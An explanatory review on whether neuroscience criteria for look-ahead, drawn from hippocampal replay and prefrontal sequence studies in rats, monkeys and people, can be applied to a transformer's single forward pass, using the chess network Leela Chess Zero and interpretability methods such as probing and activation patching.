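# Whether sequential look-ahead criteria apply to a transformer's single forward pass

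## What a forward pass computes and what look-ahead means

Look-ahead means representing states or actions that have not yet occurred and using them to choose the present action, as a chess player does when working out the opponent's reply before moving. Neuroscientists look for it in animals by recording brain activity around the moment of a choice. They rely largely on timing, checking whether the activity comes before the movement and runs through the steps of a path in order. More recently, computer scientists have begun to look for it in artificial neural networks, many of which are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer produces each output in one run through a fixed stack of layers, and it is not obvious what "before" and "in order" could mean within that run.

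In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded activity in the hippocampus, a brain structure that supports memory and navigation, while rats ran mazes with a fork. When a rat paused at the fork, the location its brain cells represented swept ahead of its body, down one arm and then the other. Each sweep took about 0.15 seconds, according to figures for the same experiments in Johnson's *On the use of cognitive maps* (2008).

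The other case is the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which couples a neural network to a search program that tries out lines of play one after another. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network takes in one board, passes it once through 15 layers, and outputs a probability for every legal move. Without search, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, and the paper presents evidence that it represents moves beyond the next one.

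An experimenter can time a rat's deliberation, because the animal stands still while a represented path unfolds and then moves. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, a study of people in virtual mazes, takes up the usual account that deliberation is slow because it involves a search through possible future states. Leela has no such pause to measure, since every board, easy or hard, goes through the same 15 layers. The network also works on all 64 squares at once. If it represents the move after next, does it do so *before* choosing, and does anything in it count as going through the moves *in sequence*?

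### Look-ahead and learned association

The definition of look-ahead requires both representation and use, but a good choice guarantees neither, because an animal or a network may simply have learned which action goes with which situation. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, a review of the evolution of intelligence, reports that rats stop pausing and turning their heads at a fork in their path once a rule such as "turn left at this cue" is enough. Similarly, Jenner and colleagues describe how a chess player can learn to fork two pieces with a knight purely from the geometry of the position. The fork is a good move because of what follows it, but the player need not represent what follows to play it.

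Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, makes the distinction exact. A *model-free* learner stores one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s: its estimate of the reward still to come. After every step it computes an error,

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 (Johnson sets it at 0.99 in his simulations). The learner then moves Q(s, a) a fraction of the way along δ. Suppose that a left turn at a fork leads to a corridor, and the corridor to food, and that all the numbers start at zero. The first successful run raises only the number for walking down the corridor. On the second run that raised number enters δ for the step before it, so the number for turning left rises too. After enough runs the agent reliably turns left.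 The number that makes it do so sums up a future, but it contains no corridor and no food. Block the corridor, and the number stays high until further runs wear it down.

A *model-based* learner instead stores a transition model, which gives the state that follows each action. Both learners turn left at the fork, but the model-based learner can choose by running its model forward, from the left turn to the corridor and then to the food. Choosing an action based on predicted outcomes in this way is called look-ahead.

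The two kinds of learning can also mix, which matters when interpreting a recording. Johnson describes a simulated rat that learns which place tends to follow which. After each lap, it attempts eight bouts of replay, which is rapid activity in the order of a path the animal is not currently travelling. Each bout starts from a random place and follows the learned transitions until the activity dies out or reaches the end of the maze. Each step updates the stored values as if the rat had walked there. At the next fork, the simulated rat uses only these values to choose, so it benefits from having represented whole paths without looking ahead when it chooses.

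A similar doubt applies to Leela. Its developers trained this version of the network to match the results of an earlier model's searches. The network might therefore play well because it looks ahead, or because it has learned a very large number of associations from those searches. We cannot tell which from its moves alone, at least on familiar kinds of position, so researchers examine the network's internal activity.

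### Place cells and decoding

In the rat, that activity comes from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's *place field*. One cell gives an observer little information, but Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) explain in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* that a population of them accurately represents where a moving animal is.

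Decoding is the step from the firing back to a location. While the rat runs, experimenters measure each cell's average firing rate at each spot in the maze. They then take a short window of time, often about 10 milliseconds in studies of replay, count each cell's spikes, and ask which location would best account for those counts. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, which uses a window of 80 milliseconds, gives the standard formula:

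P(x | k) ∝ ∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^kᵢ · e^(−τfᵢ(x))

Here kᵢ is the number of spikes from cell i, fᵢ(x) is that cell's average firing rate at location x, and τ is the length of the window. The formula assumes that spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, that cells fire independently of one another at a given location, and that all locations are equally likely beforehand. Johnson notes that the independence assumption is controversial.

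Suppose cell A fires 20 times a second in the left arm and once a second at the fork, and cell B does the reverse. In one window, A fires twice and B doesn't fire. The formula's exponential terms are the same for both locations, so they cancel, and the decoder favours the left arm by 20² to 1², or 400 to 1.

The calculation doesn't use the rat's actual location, so the decoder can return the left arm even if the animal is standing at the fork the whole time. Johnson argues that such a mismatch, which experimenters once tended to treat as error, can be a genuine representation of somewhere else, provided that the cells fire together as they would if the animal were there. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe a common check for a whole path, in which researchers randomly reassign the spikes among the cells at least a hundred times and see how often the scrambled data yield a path as good as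 the original.

### One forward pass through a transformer

A transformer first divides its input into token positions. In a language model, each position holds a piece of text, which may be shorter than a word. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, uses four positions for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (2026). In Leela, each of the board's 64 squares is a position. The network turns the content of each position into a list of numbers, 768 in Leela's case. This list is the starting value of a running activation that every later stage updates. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, call this activation the *residual stream*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a transformer as a set of such streams running in parallel, one per position.

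The updating happens in layers. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer changes the running activation h at position i twice:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + Attention(hᵢ; all positions that i may read)

hᵢ ← hᵢ + MLP(hᵢ)

Attention carries information between positions. Each position computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* from its running activation. The network compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights. For example, a square whose query matches the keys of squares with enemy rooks on them would take in information mostly from those squares. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. Leela has 24 heads per layer, each with a weight for every one of the 64 × 64 pairs of squares, for a total of about 1.5 million attention weights in a single forward pass.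 The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately.

Within a layer, all positions go through these operations in parallel. The numbers held at a given layer and position are that position's *activation*. A layer can use only the results of earlier stages, so nothing that layer 9 computes can reach layer 4 in the same run. After the last layer, Leela scores each move from the final activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. It then rules out illegal moves and converts the scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one such run from input to output, with no output fed back in.

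In Leela, any square can attend to any other. In the usual kind of language model, a mask on the attention weights lets each position attend only to itself and the positions to its left, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes in its review of the architecture. Only the last position therefore has access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model generates its next token from that position, appends it to the text, and runs again.

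A language model runs a hundred forward passes to write a hundred tokens, while Leela runs one per move. Each layer in a later pass can read activations at earlier positions, but only those from lower layers. The top layers' results from one pass therefore reach the bottom layers of the next only through the chosen token, which carries little information.

### Recurrent networks and ticks

A recurrent network passes more information from one run to the next, because it keeps some of its activations and takes them in again along with the new input. Its update is h ← f(h, x), where x is the input, h is the network's internal state, and f is the same layers with the same weights on every run.

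Some recurrent networks run their layers several times in each step of the environment before acting. Each repetition is called a *tick*. With three layers and three ticks, information can pass through nine stages using only three layers of learned weights. The input x stays the same across these ticks, so any change in h comes from the network's own computation. An observer can compare the same layer across ticks, much as a physiologist compares one group of cells at successive moments. This comparison is not possible in a transformer's single pass, because each layer ordinarily has its own weights and runs only once.

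### Reading activations and altering them

*PatchLens* divides the methods for studying these activations into observation, which shows what a model represents, and intervention, which shows what it uses. A chess position from Jenner and colleagues can illustrate both. White's only winning move puts a knight on g6, where a pawn must capture it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A network that looked ahead in this position might hold information about the rook's move while it was still choosing the knight's.

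A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. The simple form used in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) multiplies the activation by learned weights and converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. To look for the rook's move, one could collect the activations at h4 from thousands of boards, label each board by whether White's move after next lands there, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest.

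A successful probe would show that the information is available at h4, but not that the network uses it. Leela's input, for instance, writes castling rights onto all 64 squares, so a probe could probably recover them from h4 in the early layers, even when castling has no bearing on the best move. A probe may also partly compute the future move itself, by combining facts about the current board that the network never combined. Training the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights gives some measure of this, because the probe's accuracy there cannot come from anything the network learned. The same problem arises with language models. Koyena Pal and colleagues found that upcoming tokens are to some extent readable at earlier positions, but, as Jenner and colleagues note, their work did not focus on whether those representations influence the token being predicted.

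Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in an activation. It replaces one activation with its value from a run on an altered input and measures how much the output changes. In the example, a researcher runs the network on the original board and on a board with one small change that spoils the checkmate. The researcher then runs the original board again, replacing the activation at h4 in one chosen layer with its value from the spoiled board. If the output shifts away from the knight move, the network's choice depended on something at h4 that differs between the two boards. If the output doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the information may be unused or the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

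Ablation is a blunter method that removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero. For example, a researcher might set to zero the single attention weight that carries information from h4 to g6 in one head, which cuts that route but leaves the others open. However, zero may be a value that never occurs there in normal running, and a network can play worse simply because it is damaged. Researchers therefore make similar cuts elsewhere and compare the results. Patching largely avoids this problem because the substituted value comes from a real run on a nearly identical board, although it may still clash with the activations around it.

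Neither intervention shows what the altered activation represented. A large effect at h4 could arise because the network represents a future rook move there, or because it represents h4 as a weak square now. Evidence for look-ahead must show both that the activation represents a future move and that the network's output depends on it, which usually takes more than one experiment. The same is true of the rat. A place-cell decoder is in effect a probe for brains, and a decoded sweep down the left arm shows that the hippocampus carried information about that arm, but the rat's choice may not have depended on it.

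## The criteria neuroscientists use for look-ahead in rats and people

A decoded sweep down the left arm of a maze has several possible explanations. The rat may be considering the left arm or remembering it, or its hippocampus may run through familiar patterns whenever the animal stands still. Experimenters have designed tasks to distinguish these explanations, and each task tests for a result expected from look-ahead but not from a rival explanation. The seven criteria below combine those tests. They do not come from a published checklist, and none of the experiments applies them all.

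### Sweeps and replay

The tests concern two kinds of hippocampal activity. One is the forward sweep, which Johnson and Redish recorded at a fork. Forward sweeps occur during the theta rhythm, an oscillation of 6 to 12 cycles a second that is strong while a rat explores. Within one theta cycle, place cells can fire in the order of a short path ahead of the animal, a pattern physiologists call a theta sequence.

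Replay mostly accompanies sharp-wave ripples. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* (Pfeiffer, 2018) describes these as bursts of oscillation at 150 to 300 cycles a second, which last 50 to 100 milliseconds and appear when an animal sleeps, eats, grooms or rests. A replayed path typically takes 100 to 300 milliseconds, and Ólafsdóttir and colleagues put its speed at about twenty times that of the original run. Johnson and Redish recorded strong theta and no sharp waves, so their sweeps were not replay of this kind. Sweeps and replay may have different functions, and a result about one does not necessarily hold for the other.

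### Content: is the represented place in the future?

The *content criterion* requires that the activity represent states or actions that have not yet occurred. This rules out a blurred or delayed signal of the animal's current or recent location. Johnson and Redish addressed this by showing that the decoded location swept ahead of the rat more than behind it, and also did so at other important decisions, such as when a rat was recovering from a wrong turn.

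However, a rat at a familiar fork has run down both arms many times, so the arm ahead is also one it remembers. Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022), in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, point out that place cells often represent places where the animal is not, in many cases with no overt reference to past, present or future. Replay can also depict a different maze that the animal visited earlier. Experimenters therefore have to infer that a path is a future one by comparing it with what the animal does next, and a maze with two arms offers few choices to compare.

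Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, got round this by giving rats far more places to go. Four rats searched an open arena, two metres square, with 36 wells that could hold liquid chocolate. On each trial, the rat first had to find chocolate at an unpredictable well, and could then collect more at a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and moved the next day. The rats took shorter and faster routes to the home well than to the unpredictable ones, so they evidently remembered where it was. The experimenters recorded up to 250 place cells at once, enough to decode a path in two dimensions.

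They then compared each decoded path with the route the rat took next and the route it had just taken. They drew circles of increasing radius around the rat, marked where the decoded path and the real route crossed each circle, and measured the angle between the two crossings. An angle near zero means the paths head the same way. For sequences that occurred away from home, the angles clustered around zero for the future route and spread much more widely for the past one. The rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go, so the decoded paths did not simply reflect whatever lay in front of them.

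### Precedence: does the activity come first?

The *precedence criterion* requires neural activity to come before the choice or movement it concerns, because a sequence that matches the route ahead could still occur too late to help choose it. This excludes activity that results from moving or from being rewarded. The criterion matters for replay because much of it follows a reward. When a rat runs to food and stops, its place cells often replay, in reverse order, the route it has just taken.

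Experimenters usually meet the criterion by analysing only the periods when the animal is stationary, as Pfeiffer and Foster did. *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* (2022) describes a variant in which rats waited in a start box before entering an arena to dig for food. Of the cells active in the box, about 64 per cent also represented the outward route, while under 4 per cent were active on the return route alone. In one trial, activity in the seconds before departure first represented the correct food site and the path to it.

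These recordings show that the activity came before the movement. Showing that it came before the choice is harder, because a rat could choose a destination first and then represent the route while still standing in the box. In maze tasks, replay between two laps comes after one choice and before the next, so its timing does not show whether it informs the coming lap or records the last one.

### Order: is there a path, or only a destination?

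The *order criterion* requires the steps of the path to be represented one after another, in the path's order or its reverse. It excludes a simpler process in which a cue activates only the representation of the goal. For example, a rat that has learned to associate a room with chocolate at one well might activate the cells for that well without representing any route to it.

Pfeiffer and Foster looked for brief rises in firing across the whole population while the rats were still, and kept those in which the decoded position moved smoothly and far enough. Between 25 and 44 per cent of these rises qualified in each session, giving 2,028 sequences. The sequences lasted 104 milliseconds on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. All were unlikely to have arisen by chance when compared with scrambled data.

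The criterion accepts reversed order because a planner can work back from a goal as well as forward from a starting point. However, reversed sequences can also arise without planning, as a simple model in Pfeiffer's review illustrates. In the model, five groups of cells, A to E, have place fields along a track, and the rat runs it once from A to E. If neighbouring groups strengthen their connections in both directions, resting at E will tend to activate group E, which activates D, then C, B and A, even though the cells have never fired in that order during a run. The sequence results from the strengthened connections and the rat's position.

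### Preplay: order without experience

If connections formed in a single lap can produce an ordered sequence, connections that existed before the first lap might too. In *preplay*, place cells fire in a certain order before the animal has ever run on a track, then fire in the same order as it runs along the track. Dragoi and Tonegawa (2011) reported this effect in *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies* and attributed it to cellular assemblies, which are groups of neurons that tend to fire together because of how they are connected.

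Preplay, in which a firing sequence during rest matches one from a later experience, could occur without foresight. Suppose that cells A, B, C, D and E already form a chain, so that activity in one tends to spread to the next, and that the chain sometimes fires during rest. When the rat later enters a new track, its hippocampus has to assign cells to places, and it may use the existing chain, with A assigned to the first stretch of track, B to the second and so on. The resting sequence will then match the running sequence because the same chain produced both, even though the rat knew nothing about the track while it rested. Pfeiffer's review accordingly lists the possibility that replay is an incidental reflection of existing cell assemblies, alongside theories that it serves memory or planning.

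Researchers disagree about how common preplay is. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues point out that several of the classic replay studies also recorded rats before they entered the environment and found no such sequences. *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* reports a more direct test. Rats on a track could see two arms that they could not yet enter, and the experimenters then placed food in one of them. The experimenters recorded cells during rest before the rats first ran on the track and again after the food appeared, and compared the firing order in each rest period with the order when the rats later ran along the arms. The rats preplayed only the arm with food. Existing assemblies alone would not obviously favour one arm over the other, so this selectivity suggests that the food influenced which sequences occurred.

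That paper's peer reviewers were not fully persuaded. They noted that Dragoi and Tonegawa had found preplay when the animals had neither seen the track nor received a cue about a goal, which conflicts with the claim that both are necessary. They also noted that forward and reverse sequences were equally common, although one might expect a representation of the route *towards* food to run mostly forward.

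Preplay therefore shows that precedence and order are not enough to establish look-ahead, since a sequence can meet both criteria without containing any information about the future path. The sequence must also depend on something the animal has learned about its situation, such as where the food is. Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences meet this criterion. The experimenters moved the home well each day, so the rats' brains could not have been wired in advance for its location, and the sequences shifted towards the new position when the well moved.

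### Choice: does the content predict what the animal does?

The *choice criterion* requires that the represented sequence predict the subsequent choice. It excludes the theory that replay is a form of memory maintenance, in which the hippocampus reactivates representations of places to preserve the memory of them. Under that theory, sequences could represent real routes, in order and before a choice, yet be unrelated to the choice.

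Pfeiffer and Foster's results favour planning. Sequences that began away from home were more likely to end at the home well than at any other well, although the rats had spent longer in some other parts of the arena. The sequences showed no such preference for the previous unpredictable well, which was never the right place to go next. When a rat set off somewhere other than home, the sequences before the trip still matched the route it was about to take, and they represented the home well less than usual.

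Gillespie and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion with a task they designed to encourage planning. Four rats worked in a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward at any time. On each trial, a rat visited a home port, held its nose in a central port for 2 to 20 seconds, and then chose an arm. After an arm had given the reward 4 to 15 times, the reward moved without warning, and the rat had to search for it again. The waits gave the rats ample time for replay before each choice, and having eight arms let the experimenters distinguish the arm a rat was about to visit from the arm it had just visited and from the previously rewarded arm.

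While the rats were searching for a new goal, about 20 per cent of their replays of distant arms before a choice represented the previous goal, the arm that used to be rewarded, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance. They replayed the arm they were about to choose slightly more often than chance, but this effect was reliable in only two of the four rats. They replayed the arm they had just visited less often than chance. The same pattern held once the rats had found the new goal and were returning to it repeatedly.

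Replay also did not predict individual choices. If a rat needs to replay the correct arm to choose it, errors should follow too little replay of that arm. But in two rats, replay of the arm they went on to visit was equally common before correct choices and errors, and in the other two it was more common before errors. A statistical model given the number of replays of each type was barely better than chance at telling correct trials from errors. The rats stopped visiting an old goal within a few trials but kept replaying it at a raised rate through the next two changes of goal.

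Gillespie and colleagues also offer an explanation for the earlier positive findings. In their data, replay of the current goal became reliably more common only after the rat had collected about five rewards there. A home well in an arena is a place where a rat has eaten many times that day. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats might have replayed the home well because of that history, and then gone there for separate reasons.

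This explanation accounts for the emphasis on the home well better than it accounts for the trips to other places. On those trips, the sequences matched the route ahead and the emphasis on home declined, even though the home well's history of reward was the same before both kinds of trip. The tasks also differed, because in the arena the rat had to find a new route across open ground on many trials, while in the eight-arm maze the routes were fixed and familiar and the rat only had to remember which arm was currently rewarded. Rats might use replay to work out a route but not to remember an arm. Neither study tested this possibility, and Gillespie's results remain the stronger evidence about single trials because the maze task separated the next arm from the previous goals.

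Training may matter as well. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that in rats still learning a memory task, replay between trials *was* impaired before errors. Gillespie's rats already knew their task well. Replay might help an animal learn the structure of a maze and matter less to its choices afterward, which would also be consistent with a role in memory.

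#### When approach and avoidance both count

In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023) had four rats run laps of a maze with three return arms. After a baseline period, the rats received a mild shock to the eyelid in two of the arms, and they learned to take the safe arm almost without error. The 98 replays found after the shocks began showed no bias towards the arm the rat took next, the safe arm, or forward over reverse order. Nearly all of them occurred at the main reward site, where the rats waited 10 seconds between laps, and very few occurred where the arms diverged. Cells whose firing had changed during learning took part in replay more than stable cells did. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that replay was storing the new information about the maze.

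Even so, they do not rule out planning, because ninety-eight events are few and a handful looked like deliberation. One rat, standing at the choice point, twice replayed a shock arm and then the safe arm, although on those trials closed doors left it only one way to go. Ormond and colleagues also raise a problem with the criterion. Earlier studies had linked replay both to places that rats then visited and to places that they then avoided, so a planning theory could explain extra replay of either the safe arm or the shock arms, and neither result would test it well. To apply the choice criterion, an experimenter has to say beforehand whether a represented path should attract the animal or repel it.

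A related difficulty is that an animal comparing options must represent some that it will reject. In Johnson and Redish's rats, the neural representations swept down both arms, but the researchers did not investigate whether the left and right sweeps came at random or in a pattern, according to Nautilus' *In Brain Waves Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures*. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found a pattern, reported in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*. As rats ran towards a fork, their place cells alternated between representing the two upcoming paths, one path in each theta cycle, at 8 cycles a second. The alternation grew stronger as the rats neared the fork but did not appear to control which way they turned, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*.

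In such cases the hippocampus may supply the options while another region selects among them. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making* describes such a division, in which theta sequences in the hippocampus represent the alternatives and those in the prefrontal cortex predict the choice. A recording from the hippocampus alone could then fail the choice criterion even if the animal was looking ahead.

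### Flexibility: does the path change with the situation?

The *flexibility criterion* requires the represented path to change when the goal or the available routes change, without lengthy retraining. This distinguishes look-ahead from a stored habit, which can meet the other criteria. An animal that has walked one route a hundred times may activate its neural representation of that route, step by step, whenever it stands at the start. That sequence would represent the future, run in order, and both precede and predict the animal's choice, even if it were only a habit.

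Pfeiffer and Foster built two such changes into their task. The home well moved each day, and the unpredictable wells never repeated during the first 19 trials of a day, so every trip home in those trials combined a new starting point with that day's goal. The rats could not have practised those trips, but their sequences still matched the coming route better than the past one.

But the arena had no obstacles, so the way home was always a more or less straight line. A sequence could follow it by heading towards the goal, without any information about which routes were open. Pfeiffer and Foster acknowledged that they did not know whether the sequences would follow good paths around barriers. In 2022, Widloski and Foster reported that replay rerouted around barriers when the experimenters moved them. This is the closest parallel in the brain to the blocked corridor that separates a model-based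 learner from a model-free one. Replay in the eight-arm maze was much less flexible, since it continued to favour old goals long after the rats had stopped pursuing them.

### Cause: does the choice depend on the activity?

All the evidence so far is correlational. A sequence might match the upcoming route because both result from a decision made elsewhere in the brain. The *causal criterion* rules out this explanation by requiring that changing the activity also changes the choice in the way the activity's content predicts.

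Damage to the hippocampus shows that it matters for look-ahead. Comrie and colleagues cite experiments in which such damage impaired rats' ability to make choices that depend on an internal model, and studies in which it left patients with severe difficulty thinking about the future. But damage removes everything the hippocampus does, including tracking where the animal is now.

A more precise method detects a ripple as it begins and immediately disrupts it with an electrical pulse. Jadhav and colleagues did this in 2012 in awake rats performing a memory task. Pfeiffer and Foster summarise the result as showing that waking ripples have a role in working memory, which holds what the animal needs for the current trial, but not in reference memory, which holds what stays true across trials. We would expect this if replay helps with decisions that depend on recent events but is unnecessary for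 fixed rules.

Impaired memory could also explain the effects of disrupting ripples. A rat that has to alternate between arms must remember which one it visited last, and the disruption might weaken that memory without interrupting any plan. Gillespie and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and note that the effects appeared while the animals were still learning.

A later study from Redish's laboratory examined vicarious trial and error, the pausing and looking back and forth at a choice point that researchers associate with deliberation. Rats that had more ripples at the reward site did less of this at the next choice point, and disrupting ripples made them do more. If rats used ripples to deliberate at the fork, disrupting them should not have increased the outward signs of deliberation. Replay between laps may settle what the rat would otherwise have to work out at the fork. Or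 it may consolidate memory, and a rat with poorer memories may hesitate more.

The main limitation of these experiments is that a pulse disrupts a ripple regardless of which path it represents, so the method resembles ablation in neural networks more than activation patching. The experiments show that ripples matter for performance, but not whether the particular path matters. To fully meet the causal criterion, an experimenter would have to replace a sequence for the left arm with one for the right arm and find that the rat turned right more often.

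### Thinking time: does it happen when it would help?

The *thinking-time criterion* requires that the activity increase when deliberation is useful, or that more time to deliberate improve the choice. It excludes a background process that runs at much the same rate whatever the animal is doing. The steady rhythm that Kay and colleagues found might be such a process, although it strengthens near the fork, which counts against this. Pfeiffer and Foster found that sequences were equally frequent when a rat was at an unpredictable well, from which it could plan its way home, and when it was at home and could not know where the next chocolate would be. Whether planning was useful affected what the sequences represented but had no visible effect on how many there were.

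Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an experiment with people around this criterion in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*. Twenty-four volunteers learned two small "worlds", each with two paths. Each path was a fixed series of three pictures that ended in a reward of 0 to 9 points, which drifted over time. A trial began with a choice between two shapes, one for each path. Each world had two such pairs of shapes, both leading to the same two paths.

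Suppose a volunteer chooses a diamond and receives a high reward. If the same pair of shapes appears the next time that world comes up, the volunteer can choose the diamond again without knowing the paths. If the other pair appears, the volunteer has to know which of the new shapes leads to the path that was just highly rewarded. A high reward influenced the volunteers' next choice equally whether or not the pair had changed, so they made good use of their knowledge of the paths.

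The team recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. MEG cannot pick out place cells, so they trained a classifier for each of the 12 pictures, using recordings made while the volunteers looked at the pictures. They then applied the classifiers to the 2.5 seconds before each choice, when none of the path pictures was on the screen. For each pair of neighbouring pictures on a path, they tested whether evidence for the first tended to precede evidence for the second by a fixed delay. This measure averages over the whole period, so it shows how strongly the activity follows the path's order but doesn't identify individual replays.

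Pictures on the same path tended to be reactivated in forward order, about 70 milliseconds apart. This tendency was stronger when the pair of shapes had changed, which is when planning was more useful, but only for the world the volunteer was currently in. The reactivation of single pictures showed no such relationship. A single step up whenever the pair changed fitted the data better than a gradual increase with the time since the pair last appeared. A gradual increase would be expected if volunteers were simply retrieving a pair they had not seen for some time.

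After the volunteers had seen their reward, replay also ran backwards, with about 40 milliseconds between pictures. The backward replay of the *other* world was stronger when that world had come up less often in recent trials. Wimmer and colleagues interpret this as maintaining memories at risk of fading. Replay in Gillespie's rats similarly favoured places they had not visited recently, but it did so even while they were waiting to choose. The human results suggest that one brain can use replay for planning at some moments and memory at others, so evidence for one function is not in itself evidence against the other.

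The experiment has limits that bear on several of the criteria. Replay increased for both the chosen and the rejected path, so its content did not predict the choice. Volunteers made their only decision at the first step, and the paths did not branch after that. They could therefore have succeeded by remembering which shape led to which reward, without going through the pictures in between. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that people may replay paths by default even when they do not strictly need to. The design also tested only half of the criterion. It varied how useful deliberation was but gave every volunteer the same amount of time to deliberate, so the results cannot show whether more time would have improved the choices.

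### Which experiments meet which criteria

None of these experiments meets all seven criteria. In the table, "partly" marks evidence that bears on a criterion without settling it.

| Criterion | Johnson and Redish | Pfeiffer and Foster | Wimmer and colleagues | Gillespie and colleagues | Ormond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Met | Met | Met | Not met: mostly past goals | Not met: no bias to the next arm |
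| Precedence | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly: mostly between laps |
| Order | Met | Met | Met, on average over time | Partly: continuous paths, direction not analysed | Met |
| Choice | Not shown | Met | Not met: both paths alike | Not met | Not met |
| Flexibility | Not tested | Met for new goals and starting points | Partly: followed the current world, but paths never changed | Not met: lagged behind the goal | Not met: no shift to the safe arm |
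| Cause | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Thinking time | Partly: sweeps at decisions and after errors | Not met: equal rates at both kinds of well | Met for usefulness, not tested for time | Not tested | Partly: more replay after shocks began, perhaps for learning |

Widloski and Foster extended the evidence for flexibility from new goals to new routes by moving barriers. The disruption experiments provide some of the evidence missing from the row for cause, because interfering with ripples changed behaviour, but they did not alter which path a ripple represented. Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment meets the most criteria, five of the seven, but Gillespie and colleagues dispute its result on choice.

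## Prefrontal evidence that a plan can be represented all at once

The order criterion requires the steps of a path to appear one after another, as they do in the activity of place cells in the hippocampus. But a plan can also be represented all at once. A printed list of directions, for example, shows every turn together and uses position on the page to indicate their order. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports planning and working memory, suggest that brains can hold sequences in a similar way.

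### Remembered sequences in monkeys

In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained two monkeys to watch two or three targets appear one by one on a ring of six positions, then look at the same positions in the same order after a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds. The researchers recorded 3,609 prefrontal neurons in one monkey and 1,716 in the other using calcium imaging, which detects a neuron's activity through a fluorescent protein. They concentrated on the last second of the delay, when the targets had gone and the monkey had not yet moved its eyes.

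The activity of a thousand neurons can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Changing the first location in the sequence moved this point within one plane. Changing the second location moved it within another plane, nearly at right angles to the first, and changing the third moved it within a third plane. Because movement in one plane barely affects position in the others, a single pattern of activity can hold all three locations and their order. For the sequence 5, 2, 4, the pattern was roughly the sum of "5 in first place", "2 in second place" and "4 in third place".

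These planes, which neuroscientists call subspaces, involve overlapping groups of neurons. Between 32 and 38 per cent of the neurons contributed to each plane, and some contributed to several, often with a different preferred location in each. The code was stronger for the start of a sequence. The researchers could decode the first location in 30 of the 33 patches of cortex they imaged, but later locations in only 21.

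The monkeys had seen the whole sequence before the delay, so the experiment shows that a brain can hold several future movements at once, but not that it can work them out all at once. Tian, Chen and colleagues, in *Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory*, came closer to testing planning by having monkeys sort a remembered sequence into forward or backward order on cue. When the cue called for a new order, the items moved between the subspaces for different ranks through two temporary subspaces.

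Calcium imaging is also slow, so a brain that cycled rapidly through three locations could appear to hold them all at once. Xie and colleagues say their results do not exclude a finer code based on timing or replay. *Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), from the same team, also acknowledges the earlier work's poor temporal resolution. Using electrodes, which are faster, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory* that the timing of spikes within the theta rhythm was related to the subspaces for particular ranks, and that this relationship broke down on error trials. The locations may therefore be available together over a second but still have some order within each theta cycle, which lasts an eighth to a third of a second.

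### Upcoming steps in mice

El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained thirteen mice to collect water at four places in a 3 × 3 maze, always in the order a, b, c, d and then a again. They used electrodes to record from seven of the mice as they travelled the route. Each new task changed the four places but kept the same loop. Experienced mice often went straight from d to a on their first lap of a new task, before they had ever made that trip.

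In the medial frontal cortex, 74 per cent of neurons tracked the mouse's progress towards the next reward. Some also fired at a fixed point in the loop relative to a particular event, such as a reward at location 6. One such neuron fired about three-quarters of a lap after that reward, wherever the mouse was by then. Because the route is a loop, this was also about a quarter of a lap before the next visit to location 6. If the brain has neurons for every event and every lag, their combined activity at any moment specifies the whole route ahead, including when each step is due.

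The fit to individual neurons was moderate. The researchers worked out each neuron's event and lag from some tasks, then tested those values on a task they had left out. The prediction held for 39 per cent of the neurons that preferred one part of the loop, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

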